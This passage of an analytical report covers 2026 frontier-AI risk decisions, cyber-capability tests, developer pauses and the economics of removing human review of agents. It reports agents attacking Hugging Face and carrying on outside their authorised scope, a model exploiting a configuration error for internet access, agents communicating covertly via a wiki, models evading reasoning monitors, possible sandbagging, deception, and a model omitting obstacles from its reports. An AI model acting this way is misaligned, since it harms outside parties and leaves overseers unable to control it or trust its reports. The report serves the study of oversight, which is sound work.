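Hong and colleagues combined the results for all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this after seeing the low completion rates, so the estimate is weaker evidence than an analysis planned in advance. Still, it suggests a very large effect was unlikely. The stricter protections were probably unnecessary for stopping novices like these from using these models.

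Anthropic could not have known this in May 2025, because the trial had not begun. The trial also did not test everything the protections were meant to guard against. Skilled users may get more from a model than novices do, and 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine. Models have also improved since. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. A developer could reasonably have lowered its estimate of how much Claude Opus 4 helped novices, but the trial is little reason to remove the protections from a model released a year later.

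### From "High" to "Critical" in cybersecurity

Later evidence has been less reassuring about cyberattacks. OpenAI had begun planning as though each new model could reach its High level in cybersecurity. A model at that level can develop working attacks that exploit previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with a complex, stealthy intrusion into a company or an industrial site.

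As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in February 2026. No later test has established whether the model belonged in that category. But OpenAI also assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and agents running on Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July, so the February judgement was early by a few months at most.

A model reaches the next level, "Critical", if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

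On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI said that Astra did meet the threshold. The model had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but some of those flaws might have appeared in its training data. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also built an attack that broke out of a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page.

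OpenAI made both judgements about its own model, so an outside test is valuable. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the agents received only the goal of gaining administrative control of the research department's systems. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools.

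| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

This supports OpenAI's rating, but with important qualifications. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and one of Windows' built-in protections was off. A mistake in the network's setup also let the agents reach internal systems without breaking in from outside. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that the models started from "a position of assumed compromise".

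Other results suggest that a model rated Critical can still have room to become more capable. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that no model successfully attacked a fully protected target and that the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. The rating therefore doesn't imply that Astra can break into any system. OpenAI's August precaution still looks well judged, because strong evidence of the capability arrived within weeks.

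Forecasters overestimated how much models would help novices in a biology laboratory. But according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, AI's cyber abilities advanced faster in 2026 than AISI had forecast, even though AISI kept raising its forecasts. One likely reason for the difference is that an agent can test an attack on a computer thousands of times without human help, while a novice in a laboratory has to keep cells alive. Experience in one field is a poor guide to how much caution another needs.

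### When the tests run out

To rule out a danger, a company needs to know the most its model can do. If the model easily passes a test, the company learns only that the model can do at least that much.

METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In May 2026 it put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said that its current tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. If a test included only five tasks longer than 16 hours, a model that completes half of such tasks on average would have a 38% chance of completing at least four or at most one by luck, which would make it look much stronger or weaker than it is.

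AISI now has a similar problem with Zero Energy, which took five months to design. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, so it cannot show how much harder a network they could handle. AISI plans to change the next version and test starting points inside and outside the network.

A model can also do badly on a test because it recognises the test. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In biology, OpenAI's tests found little change from the earlier Astra, while one outside group found large improvements and another found both gains and losses. Thezvi suspects that the model was holding back. The groups used different tests, which could also explain the disagreement, but a low score does not rule out a danger when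 the model may be holding back.

Developers therefore have to rely more on judgement as models improve. Harder tests would help, as would tests that the model cannot recognise as tests. Until such tests exist, a company that insists on ruling out a danger before removing a precaution may have to keep the precaution for every new model.

### Where developers were not cautious enough

Thresholds mostly governed what companies did before releasing a model, but the attack on Hugging Face began during internal testing. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on what it considered the highest-risk work, mainly major training runs and its staff's use of frontier models, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools.

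OpenAI later tested the safeguards it had been using for customers and concluded that they would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. It had taken less care with agents it believed were safely contained than with models it released, and was clearly not cautious enough with those agents. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

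The public record therefore doesn't support the claim that developers are always too cautious or that they always underestimate the danger. Their precaution in biology was probably unnecessary for the risk that Hong and colleagues measured, while their precaution about Astra came just in time. Four threshold decisions are also far too few to measure calibration, particularly without stated probabilities.

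### Anthropic's pause pledge and OpenAI's pauses

In 2023 Anthropic planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. It later pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy and dropped that pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

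The argument for the change is that a pause by one company may not make the world safer. If a company pauses for six months while a rival is two months behind, the rival will spend four months in the lead. If the rival is less careful, the pause could increase overall risk. But every company in a close race can reason this way, so none of them would stop. The exception also applies when competition is most intense and developers are under the most pressure to neglect safety. A joint commitment or a law could avoid this problem by applying to all of them.

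Companies still paused voluntarily in 2026. Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI said that the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays". It also estimated that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work.

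In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked.

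The pause helped immediately because OpenAI fixed the flaws before restarting, but it did not make the system secure against every agent. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that an earlier pilot review had found further weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked this.

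Caution hinders users as well. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse, even if the work had nothing to do with cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's programming interface stops. According to Infobae, OpenAI acknowledged that its newer GPT-6.2 models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security tasks. These limits slow down some defenders trying to find flaws before attackers do.

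### The model OpenAI did not release

In late September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. UA.News also reports in *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests* that the model did not meet OpenAI's requirements for staying within a task, getting permission for actions and communicating with the user.

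This was a different kind of decision from the one about Astra in August. OpenAI had evidence that GPT-6.1 Astra behaved badly, so it did not need to assume the worst. A company would normally delay any product that failed its tests. Nobody can observe how much harm the release would have done. An unreleased model cannot harm customers, so the lack of harm is no evidence that cancelling the release was unnecessary.

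Jackson thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision, but that a private company should not be the one to make it. A company loses revenue by withholding a model, while much of the harm from releasing it could fall on other people. An outside regulator would have less reason to favour release, though it would need access to the same tests and people who could interpret them.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which the company published the same week, says OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and uses "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. GPT-6.2 Astra behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also the first model OpenAI released that met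 the company's High threshold for helping to improve AI systems. To judge whether the higher standard made a difference, outsiders would need to know how GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra scored on the same tests, and what score would have stopped the release of GPT-6.2 Astra.

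## The economic argument that autonomous agents will displace supervised ones

OpenAI slowed its own work to make its agents safer, but only after they had broken into another company. A firm that has never had such an incident may see a person who checks an agent's work mainly as an expense. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that this expense will push buyers towards agents that don't wait for people. Gwern also thinks that agents will learn and reason better than tools, but the economic argument applies even to two equally intelligent systems if only one of them has to stop for approval.

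### How review becomes the slowest step

Suppose an agent takes 90 minutes to draft a contract and a lawyer takes 10 minutes to check it. The check takes up a tenth of the total time, which few companies would mind. But as the agent gets faster, the lawyer's 10 minutes become a larger share of the total.

| Agent's speed | Agent's work | Human review | Total | Review's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
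| Original | 90 minutes | 10 minutes | 100 minutes | 10% |
| Ten times faster | 9 minutes | 10 minutes | 19 minutes | 53% |
| A hundred times faster | 0.9 minutes | 10 minutes | 10.9 minutes | 92% |

The first tenfold improvement in the agent makes the whole process 5.3 times as fast. The second makes it only 1.7 times as fast again, because the lawyer's check now takes up most of the time. Dropping the check at that point would cut the total from 10.9 minutes to 0.9, a twelvefold speedup.

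This is an example of Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If the steps that take up a share *p* of the total time become *s* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is 0.9, so the factor can never reach 10, however fast the agent gets.

Gwern applies Amdahl's law to high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounted for half the delay in each decision, speeding up the program could at most halve the total, and rivals without an overseer would trade first. Trading firms therefore keep few people in the loop, which makes it hard to intervene when something goes wrong. In 2012, a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million.

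But Amdahl's law applies to any slow step, and human review is often not the slowest. If the contract also has to wait a day for the other side's lawyers, dropping the ten-minute check saves less than 1% of the total time. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan points to many such bottlenecks between what AI can do and its effects on the economy, and he expects those effects to take decades.

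Gwern expects companies to remove reviewers for accuracy as well as speed, because once an agent is good enough, the reviewer may add more errors than they catch. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of a chess program, grandmasters at first chose most moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves the program suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Reviewers can also lose the skill they need to catch errors, like drivers who have followed a route planner for years.

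Chess is an unusually favourable case for removing people because the program has all the relevant information and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. In legal work, by contrast, a lawyer may know that a client would never accept a certain clause, even if this isn't written down anywhere a program could read it.

### When a review pays for itself

A company that cares only about money should keep paying for review when:

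cost of a review < probability of an error × loss the error would cause

Suppose a review costs $5 per contract and the agent makes a serious error in 0.1% of contracts. Review saves the company money only if an error would cost more than $5,000. If an error would cost $1,000, the expected loss without review is $1 per contract, so the company drops the review. At $100,000 per error, the expected loss is $100, and the company keeps the review.

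This assumes that the reviewer catches every error. A reviewer who catches only half of them is worth paying only when an error would cost more than $10,000. A reviewer who approves nearly everything and catches 2% of errors prevents $2 of the $100 expected loss, so the company would save money by dropping the review, although it might do better to improve it.

More reliable agents also weaken the case for review. If the error rate falls from 0.1% to 0.001%, the expected loss from a $100,000 error falls from $100 to $1. But companies tend to give reliable workers bigger jobs. If the more reliable agent handles contracts where a mistake would cost $10 million, the expected loss is $100 again, and review is worthwhile again. Better agents therefore lead to less review of the same work, but not necessarily less review overall.

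The cost of review also includes any business lost while customers wait. If each contract the lawyer holds up loses $200 in profit to a faster rival, the review costs $205 instead of $5, and even a $100 expected loss no longer justifies it.

### When other people bear the loss

The calculation changes if the company pays for only part of the damage. Suppose the company pays 2% of the $100,000 loss, and customers and strangers bear the rest.

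| Loss from an error | Share the company pays | Company's expected loss without review | Company's choice | Everyone's expected loss without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 100% | $1 | Drop review | $1 |
| $100,000 | 100% | $100 | Keep review | $100 |
| $100,000 | 2% | $2 | Drop review | $100 |

In the last case, a $5 review would prevent $100 of expected harm, but the company drops it because the review would save the company only $2. Liability law could change that decision without making the company pay for all of the harm. The company would keep the review if it had to pay for more than 5% of the harm.

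Without such a law, a more careful competitor would struggle to survive. If running the agent costs $1 per contract, the careful company spends $6 on each contract, while the careless company spends $3, including its share of the expected damage. The careless company can therefore charge less than its rival, and other people are left with an expected loss of $98.

Even a careless company that pays for all its errors may look successful for some time. If it makes a serious error in 0.1% of contracts, it has a 61% chance of completing its first 500 without one, and by then it has saved $2,500 on reviews. Its rivals may feel forced to copy it before its first serious error costs it $100,000. Very large losses add another problem. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so a $1 billion claim deters a company with $2 million in assets no more than a $2 million claim would.

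### Armed forces and the move to "on the loop"

Military commanders have stronger reasons than most companies to stop waiting for human approval. More than a decade ago, the US military was already planning to move some human operators from "in the loop", where they approve each shot, to "on the loop", where they supervise.

Suppose a missile will hit a ship in 12 seconds. The ship's interceptor takes 5 seconds to reach the missile, and an operator needs 10 seconds to judge whether the target is hostile. If the interceptor waits for approval, it arrives 3 seconds too late. If it launches unless someone objects, the operator has 7 seconds to cancel the launch, which is too short for a proper judgement. Moving the operator onto the loop therefore means that the weapon fires when nobody decides, whereas before it would not have. Some missile-defence systems already give operators only a few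 seconds to accept or override the computer's plan.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gives other reasons for governments to want autonomous weapons. Remotely piloted drones need a lot of communications capacity, often through satellites that an enemy can jam or attack, and an underwater drone may have to stay silent to avoid detection. Air combat is already close to the limits of human reactions. Watching a drone's cameras is dull, which leads to accidents. Operators are also expensive to train and pay.

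Gwern adds that the US Air Force has struggled to hire and keep enough drone pilots, and sees signs that operational pressure is turning human control into a formality. Gwern says that by 2019 the Pentagon had moved in its papers from promising never to use fully autonomous drones towards discussing weapons that people could audit only afterwards.

An army suffers some of the harm from poor control, since a weapon that picks the wrong target may hit its own side. But civilians and foreign soldiers suffer much of it, and no regulator can fine both armies in a war. Automated forces on opposing sides could also respond to each other's mistakes before people had time to intervene. Each side may prefer that both use slower weapons, but still want fast ones for itself whatever the other side does.

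### Why markets might punish poorly controlled agents

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this argument. They agree that a person who has to approve every decision usually either starts approving without scrutiny or loses out to a less safe competitor. But they regard approving every decision as an extreme form of oversight. A company can instead audit an agent regularly and monitor it so that people step in only when something looks wrong. It can also give the agent only the access its job requires, make its actions reversible, and install automatic cut-offs.

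Oversight of this kind avoids most of the delay that Amdahl's law predicts. Suppose monitoring software passes 99 of every 100 contracts and sends the other to the lawyer for ten minutes of review. With the fastest agent in the earlier table, the average time per contract rises only from 0.9 to 1.0 minutes. The difficulty is getting the software to choose the right contract.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that market forces will be the main reason companies keep control of AI, because poorly controlled systems will make too many errors to be worth using. They imagine a robot that is told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and steals them. Its owner would switch it off and have it redesigned long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. They also expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of specifying tasks for AI and supervising it, much as factory work changed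 from manual labour to operating and monitoring machines.

They acknowledge that companies sometimes compete by neglecting safety. American clothing factories, meatpackers, mines and steamboat operators did so because workers and customers bore much of the harm and could not easily judge the danger in advance. Regulation ended these races by using inspections, liability or labelling to make companies bear more of the cost. In the contract example, such rules raise the company's share of the damage above 5%.

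Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that safety can also be profitable is self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously and had the best safety record. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and Uber had to sell it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety caused much of this difference in success. However, the sample is only four companies (the fourth is Tesla). Regulators also revoked Cruise's licence, so the example is better evidence that markets and regulation together make safety profitable than that markets alone do.

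They also discuss social media as a case that went the other way. Social media companies have arguably neglected the safety of the algorithms that choose what users see, and competition from TikTok pushed its rivals to rely on such algorithms more. When a car crashes, people can usually trace the fault to the manufacturer, but researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does. Agents could resemble either industry. Investigators traced the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI because the agents left extensive records, but people might never notice an agent giving thousands of customers slightly worse contracts.

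The incidents of 2026 show both sides of the argument. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) mentions the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI agents that used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and others that attacked a software repository to try to upload malicious code. Outsiders bore some of the harm, as the pessimists would predict. But OpenAI also lost time and money by pausing its training, so it had a financial reason to improve its controls.

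Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so their reasons for optimism about companies do not address the worry about weapons. They compare civilian AI to nuclear power, where accidents mainly harm the country that runs the plant, rather than to nuclear weapons, which did start an arms race. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, adds that their framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves.

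### Whether a risk of catastrophe is inefficient

In a discussion of an essay by Shah, Wei Dai argued that goal-directed agents are economically efficient without any extra work, while the alternatives might turn into goal-directed agents under competitive pressure. Shah (2019) replied in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* that having some chance of causing a catastrophe makes a system less efficient, so safer designs have a smaller efficiency gap to close.

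For example, suppose a dangerous agent earns a company $10 million a year more than a safer one, but has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 billion loss. The expected loss is $20 million a year, so the company should buy the safer agent. But if the company thinks the chance is only 0.1%, or would pay only a tenth of the damage, it would expect to lose just $2 million a year, and the dangerous agent would look better. Shah acknowledged that people might build a dangerous system because they underestimated the risk or were in a race, but he hoped that researchers could persuade the important decision-makers.

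AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) argues that people may knowingly accept such risks. Suppose an executive values her own life at $10 million and knows that a system has a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. Her personal expected loss is $1,000, far less than she might earn by releasing it. If all eight billion people valued their lives at the same amount, their combined expected loss would be $8 trillion. She also has less reason to refuse if a rival will release a similar system anyway. A dangerous system can therefore be profitable for the people who decide whether to release it, even though Shah is right that it is inefficient for society as a whole.

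His point is stronger for everyday failures that customers notice. In 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, he says that models were already capable enough for many useful products, and that the bottleneck to releasing those products had become getting the models to behave well. This gives companies a commercial reason to fund some alignment research, but much less reason to look for a rare failure that would appear only after millions of sales.

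### Software that waits to be used

Buyers do not always seem to prefer software that acts by itself. Spreadsheets and word processors still do nothing until someone uses them, and they have not lost their market to versions that start work unprompted. Even automated trading programs, which act without approval, have narrow limits on what they may do. Firms want these programs to make money for them and would gain nothing from one with its own aims, which might lead it to break the law or lose the firm's capital.

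This history is better evidence against a universal demand for agency than against Gwern's prediction about agents in particular jobs. Spreadsheets stayed passive during decades when no program could do an accountant's work, so buyers never had to choose between a spreadsheet and a competent artificial accountant. But trading suggests that firms can want great speed and independence within a narrow task while strictly limiting everything else.

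In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) also reject the idea that the technology itself makes full automation inevitable. They think developers could do more to build systems that help people and teams work better, and that some attempts to automate all human labour are technically and economically unpromising. They attribute the current emphasis on automation partly to economic incentives and partly to the culture of computer science. If culture is part of the cause, today's agents reflect engineers' preferences as well as customer demand.

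### Planning one day at a time

A company that drops human review wants an agent with more autonomy, but it may not need one with long-term goals. Shah imagines a person who decides each day what an agent should do. The agent plans how to do it, but only for that day. It could be extremely useful without having any goals for the following week, and the person would set the long-term direction.

Giving an agent instructions once a day for ten minutes takes up only 0.7% of the day, however fast the agent is. But a faster agent does more between instructions. If it works a hundred times as fast as a person, its daily plan covers work that would take a person months, and whoever approves the plan may no longer be able to follow it. Shah does not claim that this arrangement is safe, and thinks very powerful planning over even a single day probably would not be.

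Companies could also divide longer projects among systems with short horizons. Shah suggests one service that spends an hour producing a plan and another that spends an hour carrying out the next step and leaves instructions for its successor. Together they could finish a project that lasts months, although neither service works towards anything beyond its own hour. Someone would still have to check the overall plan, because it could direct the services towards a long-term outcome that no person would have chosen.

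Some buyers will still want an agent that can pursue a distant goal by itself. Goal-directed search can find solutions that people would not have considered, such as the 37th move in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. A company that wants to grow over five years may delegate most of its strategy to an agent that plans much better than its managers. Training an agent directly to run a company would be slow, because reinforcement learning needs many attempts and each could take years. Developers could instead train agents on shorter tasks and hope that the skill carries over to longer ones. But as Carlsmith argued, even a company with a five-year plan has little commercial reason to want an agent that cares about the unlimited future.

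### From autonomy to dangerous goals

Gwern's argument gives good reason to expect companies to stop having people approve each action in fast, repetitive work where errors do little damage or mostly harm people outside the company. That would be dangerous even if no AI system had a goal of its own. Knight Capital's software lost $440 million before people could stop it, without pursuing power. People could also lose control passively, by delegating more decisions than they can supervise.

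The argument does not show that agents will want power or resist correction. Whether they will depends on what training does to their objectives. If training produces a misaligned agent in 1% of cases and reviewers would stop 90% of those agents from doing serious harm, dropping review raises the chance of such harm from 0.1% to 1%. If training never produces a misaligned agent, dropping review adds no danger of this kind, though ordinary mistakes will still get through.

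The company's calculation could also fail if the agent behaves well only while someone is checking its work. To decide whether review is worth $5, the company needs to know how often the agent makes serious errors, and it will normally estimate this from contracts the lawyer has already checked. The agent would have an excellent record on those contracts, which would give the company a sound business reason to stop checking.

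## How much autonomy people and firms give agents

If Gwern is right, people will check less of an agent's work as agents improve, starting where checking is slow and errors are minor. We can now test part of this prediction using records of how people use agents. Most of these records come from programming, where users can test the result and often undo mistakes, so they provide more evidence about minor errors than serious ones.

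### Longer turns and fewer approvals

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on whole sessions of Claude Code, which the company sells, and on tool calls by agents that customers had built on its models. Anthropic could see only individual calls from the customers' agents, such as running one command or sending one message, and it sampled almost a million of them. Claude classified the records because privacy constraints kept staff from reading them.

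A turn begins when Claude Code starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn length was about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

Turn length then fell somewhat. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that the new users used the agent differently and that people had gone back from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. The earlier rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so better models probably don't explain all of it. Turn length is also a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn.

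The approval figures are more direct evidence. Claude Code asks for permission before each action unless the user changes the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 did so in over 40%. This fits Gwern's prediction. But the comparison includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the February study had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to skip approvals from the start. If so, the figures exaggerate how much individual users changed their habits.

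### Supervising by interruption

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's interpretation is that people start by approving each action beforehand, then shift with experience to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a similar shift from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop".

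The interruption rate is weaker evidence of careful supervision than it seems. A user who approves every action can refuse a bad one without needing to interrupt, so some of the extra interruptions replace refusals. The other 91% of turns ran uninterrupted, and the records don't show whether anyone was watching. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because Claude was slow, hanging or excessive (17%). These interruptions improve the work, but they don't show that users would notice a dangerous action in time.

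Claude Code also stops to ask for clarification. It did so more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval or confirmation. An agent needs less supervision if it recognises when it should ask and then does so. However, many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that they were outside their authorised scope but carried on.

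Among customers' agents, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Overall, 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. The figures for human involvement probably overstate direct supervision, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. But a customer might review the agent's work later, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

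Claude also scored groups of similar actions for risk and autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10. Few groups scored high on both. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, as we would expect if people supervised sensitive work more closely. But trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy and only 2.2 for risk, even though a bad trade can lose money permanently. Anthropic could not tell whether these trades were real or simulated.

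The study supports part of the economic argument, since many users stop approving each action. It gives less support to the idea that they stop supervising altogether. Anthropic concludes that governments shouldn't require people to approve every action. The company has an interest in that conclusion, because such a rule would make its product slower to use, but Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't sell an agent, reached a similar conclusion.

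### Approval fatigue and auto mode

People who have to approve too many requests eventually stop reading them closely, a problem known as approval fatigue. In a later report on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reported that average use was 20 hours a week. An agent that asked for permission every two minutes would send a typical user 600 requests a week.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of the permission requests they see. This doesn't prove that they have stopped paying attention, because a perfectly attentive user would also accept 93% if 7% of requests were unwanted. To measure inattention, researchers would need to know what share of harmful requests users approve.

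Auto mode replaces most of these approvals with software. The agent can read information without approval, and it can also edit files inside the project, since users can review and reverse those edits later. Riskier actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, go to a second AI model. This model first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about any action it flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved.

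If the software blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the agent stops and a person takes over. If the agent has no screen on which to ask a person, the program ends.

Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real overeager actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The system blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions but missed 17% of the overeager ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each of these actions or someone had flagged it later, so the test left out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

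In most of the misses that staff examined, the software identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, asking the agent to "clean up" a proposed change to a program does not give it permission to overwrite the project's history.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which ten are dangerous. At these rates, auto mode would stop about eight of the ten and block about 40 harmless requests. A user who refused 7% of requests without reading them would block about 700 and stop fewer than one of the dangerous ones on average. A careful reviewer who caught 95% of dangerous requests would stop more of them than auto mode, but might not stay careful through all 10,000.

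These results support removing human approval from routine work, particularly where people have already stopped reading the requests, but not from work where a mistake would do serious damage. Anthropic says auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, though the company has not published how many users follow that advice.

### Tools for reading and tools for acting

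Anthropic can observe only agents that run on its own models. For a wider view, Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026, all using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Merlin Stein works at AISI and the University of Oxford, neither of which sells agents.

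He divided the tools into three kinds. Perception tools read information, for example by searching for tickets. Reasoning tools help analyse it. Action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or transferring money. Perception tools made up 51% of the published tools but 32% of downloads. Action tools made up 36% of the published tools and 65% of downloads. Reasoning tools accounted for the rest.

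Action tools had made up only 27% of downloads in November 2024. Much of the increase came from general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. Most action tools supported work with moderate consequences, but tools for financial transactions were growing quickly.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Stein had download figures for only 42,498 of the tools, and people may install tools that no agent ever uses. Developers often bundle several tools together, so a person who wants an agent to read a calendar may also install the tool for changing it. Software work accounted for 90% of downloads, and Stein thinks the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

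Stein's study shows demand moving from systems that only return information towards systems that act, as Gwern expected. Even if agents do act more, people may supervise them just as closely. The study doesn't show whether people still review the actions, because an agent that waits for permission to send an email uses the same action tool as one that sends it immediately.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

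In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company provided the data but took no part in the analysis.

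| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company also had more developers by the end, so the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. For every 100 pull requests before, there were now about 310. People had reviewed 89 of the 100 and now reviewed about 211 of the 310. Although they did more reviews, the number of changes that no other person had examined rose from 11 to about 99.

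This looks like the pressure Gwern described. Review became a bottleneck, and the company relied more on software and on approvals without comment. The decline in review caused no obvious harm. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they weren't especially likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix. But these measures could miss a hidden security flaw or code that will be hard to maintain in two years, and He and colleagues claim only that they found no sudden drop in quality.

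Human review still slowed the work. AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to get from first human review to approval, after allowing for size, author and month. They were about as likely as other changes to receive a human review, so the company had not singled out AI's work for less review. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go through without human review, but the study does not show whether this company kept reviewers for the changes that could do the most damage.

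It is less certain how much of the extra output AI caused, because developers chose when to start using it. The researchers' main estimate is that adopting AI and continuing to use it raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5. Other firms may gain less, because this company was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on it.

Public software projects show a similar but less consistent decline in review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted pull requests closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the existing code got these changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

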